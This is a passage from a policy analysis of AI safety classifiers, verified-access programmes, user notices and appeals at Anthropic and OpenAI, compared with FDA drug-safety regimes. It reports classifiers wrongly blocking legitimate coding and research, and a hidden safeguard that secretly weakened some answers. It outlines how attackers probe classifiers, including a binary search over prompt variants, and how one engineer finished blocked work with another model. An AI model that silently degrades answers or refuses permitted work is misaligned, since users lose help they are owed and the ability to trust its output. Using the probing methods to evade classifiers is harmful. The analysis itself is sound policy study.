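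OpenAI measured how much each tier unlocks with a set of advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, its general model at the time, completed 1.5% of them with the normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, which removes the filters around the model. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less and available only through Red, completed 95.0%. Removing the filters made little difference for these requests because the general model's training made it refuse anyway. The results provide little evidence about Blue's value for the routine defensive work it is designed for, and the test did not measure how well OpenAI keeps attackers out of Red.

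Blue access also lags on the newest models. In late November, OpenAI applied its standard safeguards to Blue users of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, while reducing refusals on those models only for Red users. Individuals can't apply for Red, so an independent researcher had the same restrictions on those models as the general public.

An individual who turns off the required account security or no longer has a registered security key can lose OpenAI's approval. Even after fixing the problem, the user has to verify their identity again and reapply to regain access. OpenAI says its support staff cannot override a verification decision.

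Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program covers its Opus, Sonnet and Mythos models. Fable keeps its public safeguards, and approved users who want the same underlying model use Mythos. Anthropic still prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion and election interference on every tier. It warns that the classifiers may block some of the work a tier allows. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. A company that exceeds the limit on users in one of the two higher tiers loses access in all its workspaces until it is back under the limit.

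Approval establishes who the users are but not whether they may attack a particular system. Anthropic requires in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and OpenAI makes users responsible for staying within their authorisation. Neither company can easily check authorisation for each request, so a verified tester who attacks a network without permission may look the same as one who has it.

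Neither company's programme pages give enrolment figures. In April, OpenAI set a target of expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Anthropic announced earlier in the year that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, which gives selected defenders early access to Mythos. Glasswing members are moving into Specialized Access. Outsiders cannot tell which row of the invented vetting table these programmes resemble without knowing how many people applied, were refused or gave up.

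### Access for biologists

Cybersecurity approval doesn't loosen Anthropic's biology safeguards, so a biologist needs the separate Life Sciences Verification Program. On September 1, Anthropic said it had set up the program with the US government and expected to open enrollment to scientists soon. By November, researchers could apply through it for access to Mythos 5.2 with its advanced biology capabilities.

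Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the participants as vetted organisations but doesn't list the checks, the research that stays blocked or the grounds for losing access. OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* is more specific about how to join that company's equivalent programme. Applicants have to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply for their organisation, and explain what they want to do. A scientist between jobs would struggle to meet those conditions.

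The benefit of approval depends on the field. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. If most scientists' work resembles that test, they would gain little from approval, but a virologist might find Fable nearly useless without it.

### Objections from defenders

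The most frustrated users are people who want to repair their own software. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) reports being blocked in April after asking Claude Code about new settings for git hooks, small programs that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares code. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer recounts asking Claude Code for easy security improvements to a product under development. Claude Code found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, but then the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer finished it with GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run, which confirmed the flaw, helped fix it and checked the repair.

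Anthropic says that users don't need verification to patch known issues. If the classifier blocked the patch, that was an error, and users should not need vetting to avoid it. If it blocked an attempt to prove that the flaw was exploitable, that was consistent with Anthropic's rule, because confirming vulnerabilities requires Defense Access. But engineers often have to trigger a flaw to know whether they have fixed it, so the rule lets unverified users do only part of a repair. Anthropic could let the model test any flaw it has just found in code the user supplies. Attackers would then supply other people's open-source code, but they would gain very little if GLM 5.3 could also confirm the flaw.

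techtipsy also objected to the application itself, starting with the wait. In October, Anthropic aimed to answer within seven business days. By early December the target for Defense Access was two days, which is tolerable for planned work but not for a company in the middle of an attack. The target for Red Team Access was two weeks, and Anthropic acknowledged that reviews were taking longer because of high demand. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier can use it while they wait.

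Applicants also have to hand over identity documents, which thieves can steal. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor had exposed government ID photos of about 70,000 users. OpenAI says verification helps it distinguish authorised work from anonymous or abusive use, which explains why it needs to check the document but not why anyone should keep a copy.

A company that joins may also lose its exemption from data retention. In April, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* said that organisations with zero data retention were not eligible. Anthropic now lets those with an exemption for Fable or Mythos keep it for internal work, while everyone else must accept retention so that Anthropic can look for misuse. Monitoring is the main protection against dishonest verified users, so Anthropic has a stronger reason to insist on it here than for the general public. Its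 planned system for keeping logs in the customer's own storage would partly address the objection to retention.

The entry rules favour established firms. A small penetration-testing company without recognised accreditation can qualify for Red Team Access only if it has been registered for at least a year, has two certified testers and can show recent work. A self-taught tester working alone, however skilled, can get only Defense Access.

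Access also depends on location. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed reasons for refusing an organisation, including local laws that could force it to share access, and customers who are mainly military, intelligence or police bodies. A European grid operator's access to the top tier also depends on a review involving the US government. Anthropic says it is working with the government to admit more organisations abroad. Its concern about diversion is reasonable, given the reseller that passed Claude on to scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. But an honest company can't remove that concern with better documents, because it can't change its country's laws.

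Both companies have strengthened account security to deal with theft. Individual Daybreak users need a physical key, so a stolen password is not enough. From December 15, Anthropic's Defense Access will no longer accept API keys, the codes that let software use a model. Until then, the keys must expire within seven days. OpenAI restricts its most permissive model, GPT-6 Cyber, to approved internet addresses. These measures can also lock out legitimate users. OpenAI apologised after an error in its verification process led it to remove some people's access.

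### Clozapine: a registry for a dangerous drug

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can also make access to a drug depend on registration. When a label alone cannot manage a drug's risks, the FDA may require a safety programme called a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS). The strictest programmes require doctors, pharmacies and patients to enrol before a pharmacy can supply the drug. Congress created the system in 2007 and told the FDA not to burden patients' access unduly, particularly for patients who have a serious illness or live far from medical care.

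Clozapine is the most effective medicine for people with schizophrenia whom other drugs have not helped. In a small minority of patients, it destroys neutrophils, the white blood cells that fight bacteria, and an ordinary infection can then be fatal. Eight patients in Finland died this way in 1975, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug in many countries. The FDA approved it in 1989 on the condition that patients have regular blood tests to keep receiving it, a rule known as "no blood, no drug". Patients were later tested weekly for six months, every two weeks for the next six months, and monthly after that, and the results had to be sent to a registry.

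The testing probably saved many lives. Honigfeld and colleagues (1998) examined the records of 99,502 Americans who took clozapine between 1990 and 1994. The most severe form of the reaction occurred in 382 of them, and 12 died. They would have expected 995 cases and 149 deaths based on the rates before the registry. The comparison has no control group, and doctors had become better at treating the reaction. It also measures the combined effect of testing and reporting, so it cannot show whether sending the results to a registry saved anyone whom the blood test alone would not have.

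The harm from missed treatment is harder to measure, because a registry doesn't include patients whose doctors never prescribed the drug. Other drugs fail to help roughly a third of people with schizophrenia, yet only about one in 20 in the United States takes clozapine. The registry is only one reason. Clozapine also has other serious side effects, and many psychiatrists have little experience with it. Going without it can be dangerous. Meltzer and colleagues (2003) found in a trial of 980 high-risk patients that suicidal behaviour was about a quarter less common on clozapine than on olanzapine, another schizophrenia drug.

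A single cut-off caused further harm. Many people of African or Middle Eastern descent naturally have fewer neutrophils without being more prone to infection, and the rules kept many of them off the drug until the FDA introduced a separate threshold in 2015. Like a blood count, a request can mean different things depending on who it comes from.

The registry itself eventually put patients at risk. When a new version started in November 2021, doctors and pharmacists couldn't get through to it, and patients risked losing a drug that is dangerous to stop abruptly. The FDA told pharmacies they could dispense clozapine without the registry's authorisation. In November 2024 its advisers voted 14 to 1 that documenting test results in the registry was not necessary for safe use. The agency stopped expecting participation in February 2025 and formally ended the programme in June. It kept the boxed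 warning and still recommends the blood tests.

The FDA thus separated the check that protected patients from the paperwork around it. AI companies could examine their own programmes in the same way, by asking whether requiring each document keeps out attackers whom account security and monitoring would miss. However, they have more reason than the FDA to keep restricting access. A blood test measures the danger directly, and the patient has no reason to fake it. An identity check gives only indirect evidence of intent, and the most dangerous applicants will try hardest to pass it.

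### Withholding general release

A company that trusts neither its filters nor its ability to vet the public can keep a model from general release. For example, OpenAI delayed its Astra model in August 2026 because it had shown critical hacking abilities in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). By late November, OpenAI was offering Astra with standard safeguards, and only vetted users could use it with fewer refusals.

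Anthropic disclosed a broader pause on November 30, 2026. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models", which delayed some launches. The pause lasts "until we can improve our misuse classifiers", which he wrote were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

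Johnson's article merges this pause with a separate decision that Amodei announced in the same essay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no incident prompted the decision. The six weeks apply to training, while the pause in general release depends on the classifiers. In the quoted passage, Amodei gives neither an end date for that pause nor a measure of the standard the classifiers must reach.

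The wording covers new models, so it does not withdraw Fable 5.2. It pauses only general release, so users could still get access through the verification programmes. Development could also continue. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a pause in development infeasible and undesirable.

In June, Anthropic had made the opposite choice with Fable 5, releasing it behind a deliberately broad filter instead of holding it back. Delaying the stronger models was the better choice if the November classifiers missed too much harmful use. The case for delay is much weaker if they blocked too much legitimate use, and Anthropic could then have repeated its June policy. Amodei's phrase "misuse classifiers" suggests that they missed too much, but he didn't specify which error was the problem.

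## What should users be told about a safeguard and its changes?

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, its safeguard against frontier AI development secretly weakened the model's answers. By June 11, after angry complaints from AI researchers, the company had apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible.

### The hidden safeguard

Anthropic's launch announcement listed classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (training another model on Fable's answers). The company promised to tell users whenever one of these classifiers sent a request to Opus 4.8. A fourth safeguard appeared only in the 319-page system card. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original wording, which Anthropic has since replaced. The safeguard covered requests about designing AI chips, training a model across many machines,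 and building pretraining pipelines, the systems that feed a new model its training text. Anthropic could weaken answers to these requests by changing the prompt, steering the model internally, or fine-tuning a small part of the model.

Anthropic expected the affected 0.03% of traffic to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, so the affected share of those organisations' own traffic could be much larger. The safeguard could have weakened up to 30% of their answers if they sent 0.1% of all requests, or up to 3% if they sent 1%.

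Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces the company's explanation to developers. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because attackers can probe it, and that making it robust takes time. A hidden one can target fewer requests, which let the company release the model quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic now called the decision to hide the safeguard "the wrong tradeoff". It would openly send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and give developers using the API a reason for each refusal. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes a spokesperson's warning that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers.

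Some users soon reported triggering the classifier. One, commenting on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a LessWrong post, reported being moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The answers were so good that the user noticed the switch only because of the notice. A reader of another critic's newsletter triggered the classifier by asking why a 2012 paper had inspired so little later work. These anecdotes cannot show how much the rate rose, and Anthropic did not include a new traffic estimate in the revised section of its system card.

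Anthropic kept the restriction and added to its reasons for it. In the system card, the company cited its terms of service and the danger of speeding up developers with weaker safeguards than its own. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports a further reason, protecting the lead that the United States and its allies hold in advanced chips and the software that runs them. These reasons are compatible, but they support different rules. An American start-up would fall under a rule against helping competitors but not under one against helping foreign adversaries. Users who don't know which reason matters most to Anthropic can't predict how it will treat a borderline request.

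### How secret weakening corrupts research

AI researchers use models like Fable both as assistants and as objects of study, and hidden weakening damages both uses. Suppose Fable succeeds at 40 of a researcher's 100 tasks in training small language models, but would have succeeded at 60 without the safeguard. The researcher could report open refusals as missing data, but would mistake secretly weakened answers for real results and publish a false finding about what the model can do. Running another 1,000 tasks wouldn't help, because the safeguard would weaken those answers too.

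Visible fallbacks let testers separate the two models' work. On the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, a log recorded each switch to Opus 4.8. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes how this let the evaluators report the tasks Fable did alone separately from those Opus contributed to.

The safeguard also harmed people whose requests it never affected. The LessWrong post describes AI safety researchers who hesitated to use Fable at all because they could not tell whether their projects would trigger the safeguard. Mowshowitz argued that openly downgrading ten times as many requests would have been less disruptive than leaving a large share of organisations to wonder whether every odd answer was sabotage. Nathan Lambert, who builds open AI models, wrote after the reversal that he had lost more trust over the secrecy than he would have over a restriction. He added in *Anthropic walks back silently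 nerfing AI researchers* that he could now easily test whether Fable restricted his work.

Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* points out that Anthropic's hidden safeguard conflicted with Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants the model to behave. The constitution asks Claude either to help as well as it can or to make clear where it is falling short, and the safeguard prevented it from doing either. Forethought also worries that a company could use the same technique against a particular political party or person, perhaps under government pressure. Nobody has shown that any company has done this, but outsiders would find it very hard to detect.

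Mowshowitz replies that all AI companies already suppress some answers in ways users cannot see, because training makes models avoid certain subjects. That is true, but training affects everyone who uses the model, so independent testers can discover its effects. They may miss a safeguard that acts only on selected requests, because it may never act on theirs.

### How much does a notice help an attacker?

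Anthropic's argument for secrecy has a sound technical basis. Many automated attacks send a model thousands of slightly different prompts and use each result to choose the next prompt. The LessWrong post cites boundary-point jailbreaking, a method from the UK's AI Security Institute that improves its prompts based on whether the classifier flags them. A visible notice shows the attacker that a prompt was flagged, which is the information these attacks use.

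Suppose an attacker has 1,000 versions of a request, ranked from most to least blatant, and wants to find where the classifier stops firing. If the system tells users when the classifier fires, the attacker can try the middle version, discard half the list and repeat, finding that point in about ten attempts. If the system instead secretly weakens its answers, their code might pass the attacker's tests 60% of the time rather than 80%. The attacker would then need about 80 answers per version to tell those rates apart with reasonable confidence, so the search would take about 800 attempts.

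An honest researcher would need as many answers to discover the weakening. A foreign laboratory can easily send 800 requests, but a doctoral student may not think to run the test. Readers of the LessWrong post disagreed about how well secrecy would work against serious opponents. One expected Chinese developers to recognise weakened answers within hours, and another replied that weakened answers are hard to recognise for someone who has never seen the model's full-strength ones.

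The post also raises the question of why Anthropic didn't hide its cybersecurity safeguards, if hiding a safeguard makes it harder to evade. One good reason is that defenders act on the answers they get. If Fable secretly gives an engineer a poor code review, the engineer may release the code believing it is safe. After an open refusal, the engineer at least knows to have someone else check it.

A company can make it more expensive to probe a safeguard without hiding anything from users. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the company charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has written anything, to disrupt coordinated attacks. It charges when the biology, distillation or frontier-development classifier blocks a request, because it considers false positives rarest for those classifiers, but not when the cyber classifier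 does. Legitimate users can still be charged for requests blocked by mistake. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, reported in The Batch's article *Behold Mythos!*, a wrongly blocked request that includes 200,000 tokens of files could cost $2.

### Four kinds of disclosure

A company can tell users that it blocked a request, why, what the written rule is, and when the rule or the classifier changed. Each disclosure helps legitimate users and attackers differently.

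| What the company discloses | Use to a legitimate user | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| That it blocked or rerouted the request | Knowing which model answered, and being able to complain or go elsewhere | A yes-or-no result for every attempt |
| Why | Finding the cause and recognising a mistake | Learning which classifier to evade |
| The written rule | Choosing a suitable model before starting work | Learning which permitted uses to imitate |
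| When the rule or classifier changed | Retrying old failures and explaining changed results | Knowing when to retry old jailbreaks |

Of the things users can be told, notice of a block helps attackers most, but legitimate users can't make sense of the rest without it. When a block switches a conversation to another model in Anthropic's own apps, a message explains the switch and a label shows which model wrote the answer. Users can turn off automatic switching, and a block then pauses the conversation instead. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes similar fallbacks for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

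People who use the model through another company's product may not see the notice. In *Is there any indication within Cursor when Fable 5 falls back*, a user of the programming tool Cursor suspected that Opus was answering some requests but saw no sign of it. A Cursor employee confirmed that Anthropic could switch models even in the middle of a reply and that Cursor had no separate indicator. Anthropic could require companies that build on its models to pass the notice on.

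In the summer of 2026, OpenAI described the notices that GPT-5.6 users might see. One told the user that a request needed additional safety checks and offered a retry on a faster, less capable model. Another said that the content could not be shown. OpenAI promised that the retry option would not switch models silently. However, an account with many risky-looking requests could face checks on everything it sent for a while, including requests unrelated to cybersecurity or biology. Some older versions of the message named the field that had raised concern, but the newer wording does not, so someone waiting for help with a spreadsheet might not realise that their security work from the previous week had caused the delay.

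Companies give the most detailed reasons for a block through their APIs. By 2025, Google's Gemini API already returned codes such as "SAFETY" and "PROHIBITED_CONTENT". Anthropic's codes identify the subject, such as "cyber", "bio" or "frontier_llm", and its documentation acknowledges that harmless work can trigger the first two. Anthropic's documents are inconsistent, however, as its *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* omits the code for frontier development. The guide's sample explanation also attributes the block to "violative cyber content", which suggests that the user broke a rule. OpenAI tells users that a notice does not by itself mean they violated its policies. This is fairer, because when misuse is rare, most people who see a notice have done nothing wrong.

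A subject code such as "bio" often isn't enough for a user to find the cause of a block, which may be in something they did not type. The scientist whose "Hello" triggered a block would have learned more from "the cause was in a saved memory". Identifying the source this way would also help attackers work out roughly which part of a request to change. Pointing to the exact sentence would help them much more, so a company might reserve that detail for vetted users.

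Publishing the written rule spares people wasted effort. Because Anthropic's help page advises against using Fable 5 or 5.1 for professional biology, biologists can choose another model before paying for this one. The page's description of the frontier-development rule is less useful. It says the rule covers "kernel development for certain non-standard chips" (kernels are the small programs that make a chip's calculations run fast), but a programmer can't tell which chips count. Attackers can also use a published rule, but they could discover most of it by trial and error. A company can also publish its categories and examples while keeping its thresholds and training data secret.

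Companies disclose changes least consistently. Anthropic's help page gives August 6, 2026 as the date of the biology classifier's update on Anthropic's own services, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms to follow. For a time, the same question could be handled differently depending on where a customer bought access. The page gives no date for the change to the cyber classifier. Anthropic recorded in the system card's change log that it had replaced the hidden safeguard, but it did not repeat the original passage. Readers have to look for that passage on sites such as Willison's or in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, where Lambert quoted it alongside the launch announcement's promise to inform users.

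Users have a hard time diagnosing problems when they don't know the dates of safeguard changes. In *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, a journalist at Understanding AI describes asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after launch and triggering a downgrade. The same question got a normal answer a day later. Anthropic might have changed the classifier overnight, or something else in the conversation might have triggered the downgrade. Users could check whether the classifier had changed if each notice included a version number and a public list showed when each version started running. The list would also tell attackers when to retry old methods, but persistent attackers retry them constantly anyway.

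### How drug regulators tell prescribers

Drug regulators have more experience announcing changes than AI companies do. In the United States, manufacturers send "Dear Health Care Provider" letters about important new risks, often at the FDA's request. Since 2010 the FDA has also published Drug Safety Communications, such as the cetirizine notice described earlier, to explain a concern to patients and professionals and give advice to each. For the most serious risks, the FDA adds a boxed warning to the label. European regulators agree on the text of similar letters with manufacturers and use a standard template covering the recommendation, the evidence behind it and how to report side effects.

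Such messages often fail to change what doctors do. Smalley and colleagues (2000) studied cisapride, a heartburn drug that could cause fatal heart rhythms in patients with certain illnesses or taking certain other medicines. In June 1998 the FDA strengthened the boxed warning, and the manufacturer wrote to doctors. From the year before to the year after, the share of users who had a reason not to take the drug fell only from 26% to 24%, 30% to 28% and 60% to 58% at the three study sites. The drug left the general American market in 2000.

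Dusetzina and colleagues (2012) reviewed 49 studies of FDA risk communications about 16 drugs or groups of drugs. Some messages had strong, immediate effects, but many had a delayed effect or none. About a third of the studies were about antidepressants, where the messages had large effects that went well beyond what the FDA had asked for.

### The antidepressant warnings of 2003 and 2004

In June 2003, British and American regulators advised against treating depressed children and adolescents with the antidepressant paroxetine, because trial data suggested that it increased suicidal behaviour. The FDA issued broader advisories in October 2003 and March 2004. In October 2004 it ordered that all antidepressants carry a boxed warning about this risk in children and adolescents. The main evidence came from 24 short trials with more than 4,400 young patients. About 4% of those on an antidepressant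 had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those on placebo. No patient in the trials died by suicide.

The FDA asked doctors to weigh the risk against the patient's need and to watch patients closely, especially at the start of treatment. It did not tell them to stop prescribing. Lu and colleagues (2014) used records from 11 American health plans to compare the second year after the warnings with what earlier trends would have predicted.

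| Age | Antidepressant use | Poisonings with psychiatric drugs |
|---|---|---|
| 10–17 | Down 31% | Up 22% |
| 18–29 | Down 24% | Up 34% |
| 30–64 | Down 15% | No clear change |

Treatment also fell among adults whom the boxed warning did not cover, though the March 2004 advisory had recommended watching adults closely too. Antidepressant use had been rising before the warnings, so it fell less from its pre-warning level than the table suggests. Lu and colleagues could not separate the effect of the FDA's statements from that of the heavy news coverage.

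Lu and colleagues treated the poisonings as a sign of suicide attempts, which is the most disputed part of their study. Hospital records often do not show whether an injury was deliberate, so they counted a diagnostic code for poisoning by psychiatric drugs. That code includes some accidents and leaves out people who cut themselves or overdosed on a painkiller. Earlier research suggested that it captured fewer than 40% of suicide attempts. Barber, Azrael and Miller (2014) objected that other national data on self-harm showed no comparable rise. The increase was also small, at about 77 additional poisonings among 2.5 million young people, and Lu and colleagues found no clear change in deaths by suicide.

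In a later study, however, several of the same researchers examined national death records and estimated that nearly 6,000 more people aged 10 to 24 had died by suicide by the end of 2010 than expected from earlier trends (Lu et al., 2020). They assumed that the decline in suicides before the warnings would have continued. Suicide in this age group rose by 57% between 2007 and 2018, while antidepressant prescribing to young people recovered, so other causes must have been important.

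Soumerai and colleagues (2024) reviewed the literature on the effects of the warnings and accepted 11 of 34 studies, those whose designs dealt adequately with earlier trends. Several of these found declines in diagnosis and treatment, followed by increases in drug poisonings and suicide deaths. The only one that measured whether doctors monitored patients more closely, as the FDA had intended, found no improvement. The reviewers concluded that the FDA should reconsider the warnings. Soumerai also co-authored the 2014 and 2020 studies, so the review is not fully independent of the findings it supports.

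There is strong evidence that the warnings reduced treatment outside their target group, but much weaker evidence that they caused deaths. The reduction in treatment alone is a serious failure of communication, because the FDA had asked for careful use in one age group and many doctors responded by treating fewer patients of every age. One plausible reason is that the FDA's suggested schedule had doctors see a young patient every week for the first month, which takes far more time than not prescribing.

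### A filter notice modelled on a prescriber letter

A good prescriber letter tells doctors what has changed, what evidence supports the change, which patients it affects, what to do instead and how to report problems. An AI company could use the same structure. The example below applies it to the cyber classifier that Anthropic added when Fable 5 returned on July 1, 2026.

| Part of the notice | What Anthropic could have told programmers |
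|---|---|
| What changed | A new cyber classifier is running on Fable 5 from July 1, with its version number |
| On what evidence | Amazon's researchers got past the old safeguards to find software flaws; the new classifier blocks their technique in over 99% of cases; weaker public models could find the same flaws |
| Who is affected | People who ask for help with coding and debugging, with the measured increase in wrongful blocks |
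| What to do instead | Continue with Opus 4.8, or apply for verified access on Opus if the work needs it |
| How to report an error | Use "Send feedback" and include the notice's version number and reason code |

Anthropic published much of this in July but left out the increase in wrongful blocks, which programmers most needed to know about. Its August announcement about biology came closer to what users should be told, since it named uses that the filter should now allow and others that it would still block.

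OpenAI's instructions for reporting errors are a good model. OpenAI asks users who contact support about repeated mistakes to include the exact message, the model and product, the time, the request ID if they have one, and a short description of the task without confidential details. Staff can use this information to find the request in the logs and check which classifier blocked it.

AI companies can avoid some of the overshoot that followed the antidepressant warnings because they can tell which users a change affects. The FDA had to address every doctor in the country. A company that runs its old and new classifiers side by side can see which accounts will face more blocks and write only to them. Everyone else can look up the change in a public log. Targeting notices this way also avoids sending so many that people stop reading them. Hospitals have a similar problem with electronic drug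 safety alerts, and van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of them.

The company should then check how people respond. If it tells users that it will block more virology questions, and nurses start asking fewer questions about ordinary infections, the notice has discouraged people it wasn't aimed at. Staff would not see this in the count of blocked requests, because a question that nobody asks can't trigger a classifier. They would have to compare the number of questions on related, permitted topics before and after the notice, and rewrite the notice if that number fell.

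A notice about a new jailbreak should leave out the attack method until other developers have had time to check their own models. Forethought suggests that companies also promise to prominently disclose any conditional safeguard and not to use hidden ones that weaken or alter answers. Under such a promise, Anthropic could still have restricted help with frontier AI development in June, but it would have had to list that restriction in the launch announcement with the other three.

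## Who corrects the errors, and who checks the company?

When a user reports a wrongful block, AI companies mostly treat the report as data for a later version of the filter. In June 2026, Anthropic asked people to report mistaken flags on Fable 5 by typing a feedback command in Claude Code, clicking thumbs-down on the fallback answer in its apps, or filing an appeal form for API requests. Anthropic explained in posts copied in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* that these reports help tune the classifiers. That may help later users, but the person who filed the report still has to reword the question or accept the weaker model's answer.

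A wrongful flag does more harm when it applies to a whole account. OpenAI runs account-wide checks after a burst of risky-looking requests. These checks have no fixed duration, and new activity of the same kind can extend them, so a security engineer could prolong them by doing ordinary work. Clicking thumbs-down does not lift them immediately. On the API, OpenAI may temporarily limit access to a model while it reviews suspicious activity, according to its *Cybersecurity checks*.

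### Appeals against bans

Banned Claude users must log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* sets no deadline for an answer and warns that replies are slower than normal. Banned users can usually export their data in the meantime. Members of a suspended organisation can request a review with a button. OpenAI puts an appeal link in its notification emails and offers a form to people who can't find the email. It gives no response time and warns that a review may not restore the account. In *False Positive Account Deactivation*, a developer whose work had stopped described a notice with no appeal link.

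Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) says that between January and June 2026 the company banned 11.4 million accounts, received about 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. About 10.6% of appeals therefore succeeded, up from about 3.3% in the second half of 2025, when Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts. The increase could mean that the company became more careless with bans or more generous with appeals.

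These figures do not give an error rate for safety filters, because Anthropic also bans accounts for other reasons, such as signing up from an unsupported country. They do not give an error rate for bans either, since only 3.5% of the banned accounts led to an appeal. About 1.2 million bans were wrong if the unappealed ones were mistaken as often as the appealed ones, and 42,000 if none of the unappealed ones were. The real number is probably closer to 42,000, because someone who runs thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal, but Anthropic would have to review a random sample of unappealed bans to find out.

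### The GPT-5.3-Codex error

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on February 5, 2026. It was the first model the company rated as highly capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI warned the same day that its monitors might affect developers during calibration. When the monitors detected suspicious activity, they sent the user's requests to the older, weaker GPT-5.2.

Some users discovered the rerouting themselves. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a paying subscriber says the tool suddenly became slower and felt different on February 12. The subscriber switched on detailed logging and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. A post in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* apparently quotes OpenAI telling affected users to verify their identity to regain access, and promising that Codex would notify users of such switches in future.

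The cause was reportedly a bug that made OpenAI's system flag users wrongly. OpenAI reportedly fixed it without those users having to do anything. But the subscriber who had checked the logs reported that the switching later came back, even after identity verification. Neither discussion establishes what the bug was or how many people it affected. OpenAI was well placed to count those affected, because each response records which model produced it.

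Restoring access repairs only part of the damage. Someone who unknowingly relied on a weaker model for two days may have accepted worse code, so the company should tell each affected user when the switch began and ended. It also should not require people to prove their identity to fix the company's own error. Vaughan reports in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* that by spring, Codex showed a notice when it switched models. Repeated flags could still move all of an account's requests to the weaker model until the user qualified for trusted access or the restriction expired.

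Similar mistakes followed. Pulsetic's *OpenAI Status · History · Incident #4954* (2026) records that OpenAI's abuse and fraud systems wrongly limited some Codex accounts in late June. OpenAI identified the problem within about six hours and closed the incident after three days. Users who reverse-engineered the software in their own devices also began to lose their accounts for "cyber abuse". *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* dates the first reports of these bans to October 12. Two weeks later, an OpenAI engineer called the blocks "mostly accidental" and said a fix was coming.

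### Who pays for a mistaken block?

According to an earlier version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, developers paid nothing for a request that the classifier stopped before the model produced any output, and the request did not count against their usage limits. By September 2026 Anthropic had changed both rules. All blocked requests now count against the limits, and Anthropic charges for some of them.

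| What happens | Biology, frontier AI development, extraction of the model's reasoning | Cybersecurity and other harms |
|---|---|---|
| Block before any output | User pays for the input | No charge |
| Block partway through an answer | User pays for the input and the output so far | Same |
| Another model then answers | User pays for that answer too | Same |

A credit usually offsets the extra cost of having a second model process the conversation from the start. For about an hour after a fallback, Anthropic also tries to send later turns straight to the second model so the user does not pay repeatedly for the same block.

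These charges deter attackers, and Anthropic limits them to categories with few false positives. Even so, most of the people who pay may be honest users. Suppose a classifier receives a million biology requests a day, 100 of them harmful. If it catches 95 of those and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest, it will still block about 1,000 legitimate requests, and 91% of those charged will be honest users. A professional virologist may also pay for blocks that Anthropic does not consider mistakes, because the work is within the classifier's scope.

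Making the first ten blocks each day free would be fairer and would deter attackers almost as well. An attacker who had 1,000 versions of a prompt blocked in one day on one account would still pay for 990 of them, while most honest users would pay nothing. Anthropic could also refund any charge when a reviewer agrees that the block was wrong.

### What happens after a miss

A company that discovers misuse usually bans the accounts involved and uses the case to improve its filter, as Anthropic did with Amazon's report. After that report, Anthropic opened a programme for researchers to submit Fable 5 jailbreaks and began setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It also promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to share its new safeguards for independent testing.

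None of this helps people who have already been attacked. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations. It banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It could notify the organisations because the attackers had identified their targets in their instructions. In a case like the invented dating profiles described earlier, the logs may contain only a victim's first name, so the company may be unable to notify the victim.

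American law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house. Anthropic made 15,079 such reports in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 concerned files that matched known material, and 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new material. For most other misuse, each company decides when to tell the authorities. About eight months before the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, OpenAI banned the shooter's account. Staff considered contacting the police but concluded that the activity did not meet the company's threshold of a credible and imminent threat.

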